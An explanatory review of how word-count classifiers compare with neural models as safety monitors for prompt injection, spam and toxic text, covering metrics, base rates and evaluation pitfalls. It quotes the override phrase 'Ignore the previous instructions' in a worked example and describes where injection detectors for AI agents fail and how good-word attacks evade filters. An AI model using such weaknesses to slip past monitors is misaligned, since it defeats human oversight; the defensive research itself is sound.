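# When Shallow Lexical Features Match or Beat Deep Models as Safety Monitors

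## What is a shallow lexical monitor, and what is it compared with?

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads an input, an output or a file and flags it as harmful or as an attack. Email providers use monitors to catch spam, social platforms use them to catch abusive comments, and antivirus firms use them to catch malware. Companies that offer language models use them to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will process. Many newer monitors are large neural networks, but in several published comparisons a model that only counts words scores about as well, and occasionally better. This is puzzling because the task seems to require understanding the text. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety classifier for Polish, reports typical scores of 0.868 for a word-count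 model and 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural network on the same validation data. The word-count model trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Text as counts

A lexical monitor uses lexical features, which record the words or character strings in a text but not their meaning. The simplest set is the bag of words, which counts how many times each word occurs and ignores word order. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, illustrate it with a film review reduced to counts such as six for "it", five for "I", four for "the", and one each for "sweet" and "whimsical".

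N-grams, sequences of n adjacent words or characters that each count as one feature, restore some of the order. "Previous instructions" is a word bigram. Character n-grams help with odd spellings, since "ignore" and "ign0re" are different words but share the string "ign". *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, uses a fairly standard set of single words and bigrams, leaving out any term that occurs in only one document or in more than 95% of them.

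Raw counts give too much room to words like "the". The usual correction is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

tf-idf(w, d) = tf(w, d) × log(N / df(w))

Here tf(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(w) is the number of documents that contain w. Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula. If "the" occurs in 9,000 of 10,000 prompts and "ignore" occurs in 100, "the" gets a multiplier of ln(10,000/9,000), about 0.11, and "ignore" gets ln(100), about 4.6. One "ignore" then weighs over forty times as much as one "the". The formula uses no labels, so the classifier has to learn which rare words go with attacks.

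### From counts to a verdict

Multinomial naive Bayes compares how probable the words of a text are in each class, on the simplifying ("naive") assumption that every word occurrence is independent of the others once the class is fixed. In logarithms the comparison becomes a sum:

log-odds of attack = log [P(attack) / P(benign)] + Σ count(w, d) × log [P(w | attack) / P(w | benign)]

The first term reflects how common attacks are in the training data. Each word then adds a fixed amount, positive if it is more frequent in attacks and negative if it is more frequent in harmless text. Training consists of counting, with P(w | c) estimated as one plus the number of times w occurs in class c, divided by the sum of the total number of words in class c and the vocabulary size. Without the added one, a single word that never occurred in the attack examples would make the probability of an attack zero,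 whatever else the text contained.

Jurafsky and Martin train a classifier on three negative and two positive film reviews, then apply it to the phrase "predictable with no fun". The classifier ignores "with" because the word never occurs in training. Converted to log-odds in favour of "negative", their figures are +0.41 for the prior, +0.53 for "predictable", +0.53 for "no" and −0.85 for "fun". The total is +0.62, or odds of nearly two to one that the review is negative.

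Logistic regression has the same additive form but arrives at its weights differently. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, set it out, the model multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds a constant b (the bias), and turns the sum z into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are both linear classifiers, which add up one learned weight per feature and compare the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's counts alone. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to reduce its errors on the training examples, so two words that always appear together split the weight between them.

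The following weights are invented, and x is a plain word count.

| Feature | Weight | "Ignore the previous instructions" | "The previous instructions ignore the wiring diagram" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | +1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| instructions | +1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| previous | +0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0.0 | 1 | 2 |
| wiring | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| diagram | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| bias | −2.5 | | |
| **z** | | +1.4 | +0.9 |
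| **P(attack)** | | 0.80 | 0.71 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags both texts, although the second is only a complaint about an assembly manual. Adding bigrams does not help, because "ignore the", "the previous" and "previous instructions" also occur in the complaint. The trigram "ignore the previous" would separate this pair, but a correction slip that reads "Ignore the previous instructions, the shelf goes in upside down" contains every n-gram of the attack. Flagging harmless text because it contains words or phrasing typical of attacks is called over-defense. The monitor can just as easily miss an attack. If none of the words in "Disregard what you were told earlier" has any weight, z stays at −2.5 and the predicted probability of an attack is 0.08.

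### The neural monitors

The word counter is most often compared with a fine-tuned encoder. Encoders such as BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and the later RoBERTa and DeBERTa turn each piece of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the text, so "ignore" as a command and "ignore" in a complaint about a manual get different representations. Their makers first train them on large amounts of unlabelled text. A developer then adds a small classification layer and fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on labelled examples. Shire and Kim, for instance, fine-tuned DeBERTa with three passes over about 27,000 labelled prompts.

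A guard model is a neural network trained to judge prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and it usually comes ready to use. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained on a broad list of harms, while its Prompt Guard is a small classifier for malicious prompts. Prompt Guard is also a fine-tuned encoder, so the two categories overlap. In practice, guard models are distinct because someone other than the user chose the training data.

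Another option is to skip training and ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two such models a user's request and text returned by a software tool, and asked whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. To get a graded score rather than a yes-or-no answer, Liu used the probability that the model's first generated word would be "Yes" relative to the probability that it would be "No".

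An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b, where h is a vector of activations from some layer. Logistic regression over word counts uses the same formula with word counts in place of h. The activations at the word "ignore" already depend on the words around it, through many layers of nonlinear computation. A linear probe is therefore not a lexical model, though people tend to group probes with the simple methods. Running one also requires running the network that produces the activations.

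In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) show that linear monitors can perform very differently depending on their features. They trained the same classifier, logistic regression, once on TF-IDF features and once on the output of a frozen sentence encoder, a network that maps a whole text to one vector. The second model is similar to a probe, except that its features come from a separate encoder and not from the language model being protected. On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, the encoder model scored 0.83 on macro-F1, a summary score defined below, and the TF-IDF model scored 0.60. On prompts from other sources, where the harmless ones deliberately contained attack vocabulary, the TF-IDF model scored 0.81 and the encoder model 0.61.

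### Measuring a monitor

Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro-averaging pools the decisions from all classes, so the common classes dominate.

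All of these depend on the threshold the operator sets, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Papers also call it AUROC or ROC-AUC.

The FPR matters most because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5% screens 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are attacks. It catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 16% and its F1 is 0.28. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the same monitor would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.95. Its AUC is the same in both cases, so AUC doesn't reflect this difference. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of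 the time.

The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use to convert test results to realistic conditions, is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of attacks in the traffic. When π is small, better recall hardly moves the result. Perfect recall in the example above would lift precision from 16% to 17%, while an FPR of 1% would lift it to 49%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% if one in a thousand is, and a tenfold cut in the FPR is what it takes to get back to 47.4%.

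Tests of real detectors show the same pattern. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or payment services. One logistic regression had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. That precision rose to 0.117 if the harmless records were all ordinary and fell to 0.039 if they were all built to resemble attacks. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

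For this reason, some researchers now report recall at a fixed low FPR, most often 1%. *PromptShield* (2025) argues for this after measuring a recall of 22.8% and an FPR of 2.9% for Meta's first Prompt Guard. It considers even that FPR too high for practical use, because no model provider would want to block 3% of harmless requests. The result of comparing a word counter with a neural network can depend on whether the metric is F1, AUC or recall at 1% FPR, so a claim that one "matches" the other is incomplete without the metric.

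### Three claims in one sentence

A claim that word counts match the neural model also needs to include the setting, because it can mean that they match on a benchmark, under distribution shift, or in use.

The benchmark claim rests on an in-distribution test, which uses examples drawn from the same sources as the training data. On such a test, Shire and Kim found an F1 of 0.966 for TF-IDF with logistic regression and 0.988 for DeBERTa. Results like this are common and usually reliable for data of that kind. But both models could have learned a dataset artifact, a regularity that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was built.

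Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Under shift, a shallow model and a deep model can tie because both fail. In the experiments of Abbasi and colleagues, TF-IDF with logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent records, and a neural detector trained on the same records reached 0.998. On AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other people, the two scored 0.520 and 0.481, which is close to chance. A prompted language model, trained on neither benchmark, reached 0.930 on the same AgentDojo records. Saying that word counts matched the neural model under shift would therefore be true but quite misleading. A comparison under shift should include the level of performance as well as the gap, and should specify the kind of deep model.

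A claim about how well a monitor works in use must also account for how rare attacks are, a threshold chosen in advance, and the harm from each mistake. Liu came closer to these conditions by replaying the tool calls of agent benchmarks and running the tools' outputs through fifteen released detectors, all of them neural. At an FPR of 1%, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a widely used benchmark, and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a changed password. An agent's task involves several tool outputs and a single flag is enough to stop it, so PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of tasks that contained no attack. The replayed attacks were fixed, and an adversary who adapts to the detector would presumably do better. If benchmark scores predict so little about how neural detectors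 perform in agents, matching them on a benchmark doesn't show that a word counter would match them in an agent.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

A comparison of the two kinds of model is informative only if both were trained on the same labelled data. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) trains TF-IDF with logistic regression and DistilBERT on one corpus of 82,255 emails, with the same preprocessing and tests, so that any difference in robustness to manipulated emails can be attributed to the architecture. DistilBERT has also been pretrained on unlabelled text, but that is part of the advantage of using an encoder. Neural models also vary from one training run to the next. Shire and Kim trained each of theirs five times, and the threshold that gave DeBERTa its best F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while the linear model's threshold was 0.518 every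 time.

Many striking results come from a different design, in which a researcher trains a simple baseline on part of a dataset and compares it with an off-the-shelf neural model that was not trained on that dataset. Akinrele and Gowda's experiments include both designs, so the effect of training data can be seen. On their in-distribution test, at a false-positive rate of 5%, TF-IDF caught 62% of the harmful prompts and LLM Guard, a released scanner, caught 27%. However, LLM Guard's classifier is a DeBERTa model, and another DeBERTa model that they fine-tuned on the same data as the TF-IDF model caught 94%. Training data explains most of the scanner's shortfall, perhaps together with a mismatch of purpose, since much of the test material came from jailbreak collections and the scanner is designed to detect injections. The figures are rough because each test split held only 40 harmless prompts,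 so a false-positive rate of 5% means two of them were flagged.

The comparison can also be biased in the detector's favor. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, the benchmark on which the detector did so well. A baseline that hadn't been trained on those inputs would look worse than it deserved. Different thresholds can also distort the comparison. Shire and Kim report released detectors separately from the ones they trained, partly because the released ones use a default threshold and the others use one tuned to the benchmark. Comparing detectors by AUC removes the effect of the threshold, but it doesn't correct for differences in training data.

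Lopsided comparisons do help a team with some labelled examples of its own decide whether to install a released monitor or spend an afternoon training a linear one. They cannot show whether the task requires more than lexical features.

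## Why did counting words work against spam?

Spam filtering is one of the oldest uses of a lexical monitor. In the 1990s people filtered junk mail with hand-written rules, which they had to revise whenever spammers changed their messages. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) proposed learning the filter from mail that users had already sorted.

### From hand-written rules to naive Bayes

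Sahami and colleagues trained a spam filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on the 251 that arrived afterwards. The filter recorded only whether a word was present in a message, and it kept the 500 features that carried the most information about whether a message was junk. It used naive Bayes to combine these features into a probability. Because losing a real message is worse than reading a junk one, the filter called a message junk only if it estimated the probability at more than 99.9%. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk with a precision of 97.1%. The precision was that high partly because most of the mail in the collection was junk, and the filter wrongly flagged 6.6% of the legitimate messages.

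Adding about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "FREE!", hardly changed the result, but adding some 20 features from outside the text raised recall to 98.3% and eliminated the false positives. These features included whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message had an attachment and when it arrived.

The researchers acknowledged a weakness in that test. The users had already deleted many legitimate messages before anyone collected their mail, so the test set lacked messages that people read once and throw away. For a more realistic trial, the researchers trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year and ran it on all 222 messages from the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages (80%) and flagged 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. Two of those were news stories. The third was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam",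 so it contained all the words of the original.

In 2000 Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, asked what such errors cost. They counted a blocked legitimate message as λ times as bad as a missed spam and compared the filter with having no filter at all:

total cost ratio = spam messages received / (λ × legitimate messages blocked + spam messages missed)

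The researchers' corpus held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. At the strictest threshold, a basic version of the filter missed 126 spams and blocked about two legitimate messages. The filter's score is the total number of spams divided by its weighted errors, where each blocked legitimate message counts as λ missed spams. Below 1, the user is better off without the filter. If both errors count equally, the score is 481/128, or 3.8. For a mail system that deletes blocked messages unread, the researchers suggested a λ of 999, which lowers the score to 481/2,124, or 0.23. One version, which used exactly 300 words, blocked no legitimate messages and scored 2.86, but no other vocabulary size they tried gave a score above 1. They concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough to delete mail, although it was useful if the sender of a blocked message got a chance to resend it.

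The method became widely known among programmers after Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives. Graham had first spent six months writing rules. Flagging every message that contained "click" caught 79.7% of the spam, with 1.2% false positives, but the last few percent were very hard to catch without blocking more real mail. The statistical filter counted words and other character strings in about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages, including their headers and HTML code. It gave each string a spam probability and combined the fifteen probabilities furthest from 0.5. One of the strongest signs of spam was "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red.

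*Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports results from an improved version of Graham's filter. In one month, it missed 4 of about 1,750 spams. By then it had also wrongly flagged 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, a rate of 0.06% that Graham considered too uncertain to trust. Both results come from Graham's own mailbox, and he kept adjusting the filter. An academic filter from 1998 had caught 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham attributed the difference mainly to the older filter ignoring message headers, and partly to its training set of only 626 messages.

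By 2006 naive Bayes was common in commercial and open-source spam filters, but researchers did not always distinguish between its versions, which differ, for example, in whether a word's second occurrence in a message counts. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras, 2006) compared five versions on six new datasets, keeping the messages in chronological order and retraining as a personal filter would. More elaborate versions were not necessarily better. In 2007 Seewald tested plain naive Bayes and two extended variants on about 65,000 messages from seven users. All three performed about equally well, and the plain version deteriorated least over time.

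### Why the task suits word counts

It is a little surprising that counting words worked, because, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues noted, a message is spam if someone mailed it blindly to thousands of people, whatever it says. They explained that spam forms a genre of its own and is often about things that legitimate mail rarely mentions.

Graham also argued that evading the filter would reduce spammers' income. Spammers can get around other barriers, but they have to deliver their message, which is usually a sales pitch and at least a link. A spammer who cuts the pitch to "have a look at this" will probably get past the filter, but fewer people will respond. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million at best, so even a small drop could make spam unprofitable.

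Labels were also easy to get, because recipients sort their own mail. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that every deletion would add a training example. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek could train on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. These labels are noisy because users make mistakes and disagree about what spam is.

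A filter trained on one person's mail has the further advantage of learning what that person normally receives. Graham got a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password that a spammer who didn't know him could not guess. Because the filter relied on counting words, it had trouble catching spam that offered contract programming, which used the same words as Graham's real mail.

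Much of the evidence that a message was spam was in its headers rather than its wording. Headers record the servers and software that handled a message, and spammers seem to change these less often than their text. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested a logistic regression on four-character strings. ("Ham" means legitimate mail.) In one mailbox, the filter did almost as well with the headers alone as with the whole message, and clearly worse with the body alone. In another, removing the headers increased the overall error roughly tenfold. The success of early filters is therefore good evidence that counting character strings was enough to recognise spam, but weaker evidence that the language of a message was enough.

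### How spammers changed their wording

Spammers responded by disguising suspicious words with odd spellings and punctuation. This tends to backfire against a filter that keeps learning. As Graham pointed out, a deliberate misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct word, because almost nobody uses it in ordinary mail. The filter needs only a few labelled examples to learn each new spelling.

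Adding innocent words is a better way to evade a filter, since each one lowers a linear classifier's spam score. Lowd and Meek measured the effect on naive Bayes and on logistic regression, which they call a maximum entropy filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already used that trick, but well-chosen words worked. Without any access to the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages needed no more than 30. Before these attacks, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate. But it gave some words very large weights, which an attacker with test messages could find and exploit.

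The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. In a preliminary experiment, their strongest attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for logistic regression. They then added disguised spam to the training data, gave it extra weight, and retrained both filters. Each filter then blocked about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not the spam was disguised. But the disguised test messages used the same word lists as those in the training data, so the experiment shows recovery from an attack the operator has already seen. An attacker who finds new words faster than the operator retrains would stay ahead. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that the operator would be faster.

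When nobody is targeting a particular filter, old training data may do less harm than people expect. In one of the mailboxes that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied, the filter's AUC fell only from about 99.985% to 99.975% when the training messages were roughly ten months old. Updating only the spam examples was riskier, because the filter then made more mistakes on legitimate mail.

### Where the public corpora came from

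Few people will publish their inbox, so researchers have usually built public corpora by taking legitimate messages from one place and spam from another. In Ling-Spam, for example, the corpus of Androutsopoulos and colleagues, all the legitimate messages come from the archives of the Linguist list, a moderated mailing list about linguistics, and all the spam comes from the first author's mailbox. A classifier could therefore do well by checking whether a message is about linguistics. The researchers acknowledged that the list covered a narrower range of topics than ordinary mail, although it also carried job advertisements and angry replies. They suggested that the results applied most directly to filters for open mailing lists.

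Enron-Spam, which Metsis and colleagues built for their comparison, looks more like real mail, but its legitimate mail and spam also come from different sources. According to *Spam Mails Dataset* (2025), a re-release of 5,171 of its messages, the legitimate mail came mainly from the inboxes of six employees of the energy company Enron. The spam came from other collections, including the SpamAssassin corpus and Project Honey Pot. The two classes probably also differ in age by several years, because Enron went bankrupt in late 2001 and Metsis and colleagues described their spam as fresh in 2006. Keeping each class in chronological order does not remove that gap. A filter could identify much of the legitimate mail from the names of Enron staff and the vocabulary of the energy trade, without learning anything about spam.

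The SMS Spam Collection, which Almeida and colleagues released in 2011, has a similar problem. More than half of its spam comes from a British website where people complained about unwanted texts, while most of its legitimate messages come from a corpus gathered at the National University of Singapore. Local slang and spelling can therefore help distinguish spam from legitimate messages.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested the effect of such a mismatch by training a filter on a mailbox's most recent month of spam and progressively older legitimate mail from the same mailbox. As the legitimate training mail got older, the filter still missed almost no new spam but flagged more of the new legitimate messages, because it had learned to recognise new mail. To find out how, they trained the same filter to tell new messages from old and looked at the strings it relied on, which included server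 names, software versions and time-zone codes. Once they removed those strings, mixing mail of different ages no longer made the filter less accurate.

The shortcut of treating new messages as spam was visible because both the spam and the legitimate messages in the test set were new. If a mixed-age collection had been split at random, the test set would have contained old legitimate messages and new spam, and the same shortcut would have raised the score. High accuracy on Ling-Spam or Enron-Spam may reflect a shortcut like this, for both word counters and neural networks.

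### Comparisons with newer models

Fine-tuned neural models are generally more accurate on these corpora. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on Ling-Spam, the SMS Spam Collection, the SpamAssassin corpus and Enron mail. Spam-T5, a fine-tuned language model, was the most accurate, ahead of naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Spam-T5 also did well with only a few labelled examples. Pretraining should help most in that setting, since a word-counting model has no information about a word until that word appears in a labelled message.

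However, deeper models do not always do better. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports results for several classifiers trained on text messages. BERT reached an accuracy of 99.33%, missing 1.06% of the spam and flagging 0.30% of the legitimate messages. FastText was only slightly behind, although it is close to a bag of words: it averages learned vectors for the words in a text and applies a linear classifier. An SVM missed 9.53% of the spam and a convolutional neural network missed 7.84%, both far more than BERT. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) cites accuracies of 96.2% for naive Bayes and 94.5% for a linear SVM, both with TF-IDF, on a standard SMS benchmark. Those figures come from a separate experiment, so they are only roughly comparable with BERT's.

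Scores on live traffic can be much lower. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) uses 43,741 messages from a working SMS service, labelled by whether the phone carriers delivered them. A fine-tuned DeBERTa reached an AUC of 0.901 and an F1 of 0.841 on held-out messages. The task may be harder partly because the labels are the decisions of other filters, which are not always right. According to the paper, the most important next step is to compare TF-IDF and the neural models on a single time-ordered split. That comparison has not been run, so the size of the neural model's advantage on this traffic is unknown.

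Prompted language models need no labelled mail. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, classified 95% of emails correctly when half of them were phishing. When phishing made up 10% of the mail, its best F1 was 0.864. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across the models tested, average F1 on the 10% set was 0.793 with a plain prompt and 0.657 with a more rigid template. An operator with no labels, or with mail from an unfamiliar source, might well accept this performance, but one with years of sorted mail has less reason to.

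Machine-written phishing is a harder test for word counts, because a language model can easily reword a whole message while keeping the request intact. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which such rewording substantially reduced the accuracy of SVMs, logistic regression, Gmail's spam filter, and other commercial products. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports that rewording also hurts detectors based on language models, but it cites work by Greco and colleagues in which small traditional models were very good at spotting machine-written phishing. The two findings on traditional models may be compatible, because a word counter trained on machine-written examples can learn their typical phrasing, while one trained on older mail has had no such examples to learn from.

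The available test material is also rather weak. For *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), researchers generated about 300 phishing emails with ChatGPT and Llama, but only 88 were usable. The models' safety training had made many of the others unconvincing. A criminal using a model without those restrictions would probably produce emails that are harder to catch.

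## Does toxicity detection need more than offensive vocabulary?

Unlike spam emails, abusive comments have no headers and usually no links, so a classifier has little to work with except the language. Simple lexical features can still come close to a neural model. The Polish classifier in *Baszta*, a fine-tuned version of the encoder HerBERT, sorts texts into five overlapping categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its lexical baseline applies one logistic regression per category to TF-IDF features of single words, word pairs and strings of three to five characters. On the validation data, the baseline's macro-F1 was about four points below the neural model's. On an outside test set, the baseline scored 0.462 and the neural model 0.496.

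The validation gap is probably wider than four points. In micro-F1, the neural model scored 0.959 and the baseline 0.883, a gap of 7.6 points. The two models' thresholds also came from different data. With thresholds refitted on one half of the validation data, the neural model reached a macro-F1 of 0.952 on the other half, which would put it about eight points ahead of the baseline. About 5% of the validation texts also appear in the training data, so all of these scores may be slightly too high.

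The outside set provides almost no basis for ranking the two models. It contains 520 harmful requests, of which 505 count as crime and only four as vulgar, and no harmless text. Always answering "crime" scores a micro-F1 of 0.910 on part of this set, compared with 0.642 for the word counter and 0.778 for the neural model. Macro-F1 gives the four vulgar requests as much total weight as the 505 criminal ones, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance. The results do show that both models transferred badly when their thresholds suited ordinary text.

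How much vocabulary helps also seems to depend on the category. An early version of the neural model scored above 0.96 on vulgarity, sexual content and crime, but only 0.743 on hate. Vulgarity is almost by definition a matter of vocabulary, whereas hate requires hostility towards a person or group, which depends on who the target is and what the writer is claiming.

### Comparisons on English data

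Early research on hate speech usually started with word counts. According to *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (2025), Warner and Hirschberg were among the first to train a hate speech classifier, and they used an SVM. Waseem and Hovy showed in 2016 that character n-grams worked well on tweets. Encoders later came to dominate the research competitions, and a system built on RoBERTa won OffensEval, a shared task on offensive language, in 2020.

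*Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) compared 38 model configurations on the same datasets. The table shows F1 on the hateful or insulting class for two of them, next to the score of a monitor that flags everything.

| Dataset | Texts | Share hateful | Flag everything | TF-IDF + logistic regression | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets | 24,783 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
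| Waseem and Hovy tweets | 16,672 | 32% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Impermium comments | 6,594 | 26% | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| The three combined | 48,049 | 58% | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Large balanced collection | 267,388 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The published F1 scores in the Waseem and Hovy row are close, at 0.880 for the word counter and 0.897 for RoBERTa. But they are consistent with the published accuracies only if they measure F1 on the harmless tweets, which are the majority. Working back from the accuracies gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.78 on the hateful tweets. The word counter caught about 56% of the hateful tweets and RoBERTa about 76%.

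The models do perform similarly on the Davidson tweets, but the labels make the task easy. The original annotators marked 6% of the tweets as hate speech and 77% as merely offensive. Abusaqer and colleagues, following earlier work, merged the two groups, so the task is roughly to detect offensive language, which a list of offensive words can nearly do.

In contrast, on the Impermium comments, which are labelled for insults, logistic regression caught about 44% of the insults and RoBERTa caught 82.5%, at similar precision. People can insult each other with ordinary words. The dataset is also small, which favours a model that has already learned the language in pretraining.

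In the combined dataset, a text's source partly predicts its label, because most of the Davidson tweets are hateful and most of the other texts are not. A model that recognised only the source would be right 76% of the time. On the combined dataset, logistic regression narrowly beat all 22 recurrent, convolutional and graph networks, the best of which scored 0.886. Those networks can use word order but lack RoBERTa's pretraining, so pretraining probably explains more of RoBERTa's lead than word order does.

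On the large collection, the best of those networks did beat logistic regression, scoring 0.860 against 0.837. However, an SVM with a curved decision boundary scored 0.887 on the same TF-IDF features as logistic regression. More than half of the gap between logistic regression and RoBERTa therefore came from using a linear classifier, not from the lexical features. Some of the SVM's gain may be memorisation, because this collection was the raw version, with duplicate posts left in.

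### Why the words predict the label

Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so researchers search for them. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications on toxic content and found that most of the data came from social media, especially Twitter. Researchers typically collected tweets by keyword, hashtag or location. A search for slurs misses people who express the same hostility politely. Even if the harmless examples come from the same search, most of the hateful ones are explicit enough for a word counter to catch.

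A few authors or topics can also dominate one class. In 2019 Wiegand and colleagues found that two authors had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and that a single author had written nearly all of the racist ones. Many of the sexist tweets were complaints about women commenting on football, so words like "announcer" and "football" predicted sexism. Arango and colleagues reported the same problem with authors that year. A classifier trained on such data can score well by recognising a person's style or favourite subject. Random splitting doesn't expose this problem, because tweets by the same author end up in both the training and the test data.

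Annotators can also judge a text by a slur or swear word before they consider the context. In a 2019 study of racial bias, Sap and colleagues asked people to rate tweets for offensiveness. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English. Without that information, some had apparently been reacting to the dialect. A classifier that accurately learns their labels will reproduce that reaction.

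Labelling conventions also differ between datasets, which may explain part of the advantage of trained models over prompted ones. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on 36 English datasets to produce HIPPO. Over 17 tasks, HIPPO averaged 70.3, mostly in macro-F1, compared with 68.5 for the best published systems and 55.3 for a prompted GPT-5-mini. They then retrained it once for each test dataset, leaving out that dataset's training examples, and the average fell to 56.4. The same base model averaged 50.4 when prompted, so training on other hate-speech datasets added only six points, while including the test dataset's own training examples added about 14 more.

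These conventions can be specific to one dataset. On a HatEval task that includes judging whether hate targets an individual or a group, HIPPO scored 80.0 with HatEval's training examples and 29.3 without them. Edman and colleagues suspect that HatEval's guidelines or collection methods differed from those of two similar datasets, because about half of its training examples are targeted, compared with 85% or more in the other two. Training on a dataset exposes a word counter to that dataset's conventions, which a prompted model has to infer.

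### What reliance on vocabulary costs

In 2018 Dixon and colleagues described one of the first known biases in toxicity classifiers. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data, which came from Wikipedia discussion pages, but in only 0.5% of all comments. Classifiers trained on such data gave higher toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people stated their identity. Sap and colleagues found a similar bias against dialect, with classifiers up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. The people most exposed to false alarms therefore include those the monitor is supposed to protect.

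Swearing also causes detectors to flag harmless text. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on text that language models wrote about identity groups. Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scoring service, correctly passed 81.5% of the harmless texts by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those by GPT-4. Profanity appeared in 17% of these GPT-3.5 texts and 53% of these GPT-4 texts, often just for emphasis. GPT-4's text was also harder to read and more varied, so profanity may not explain the whole drop.

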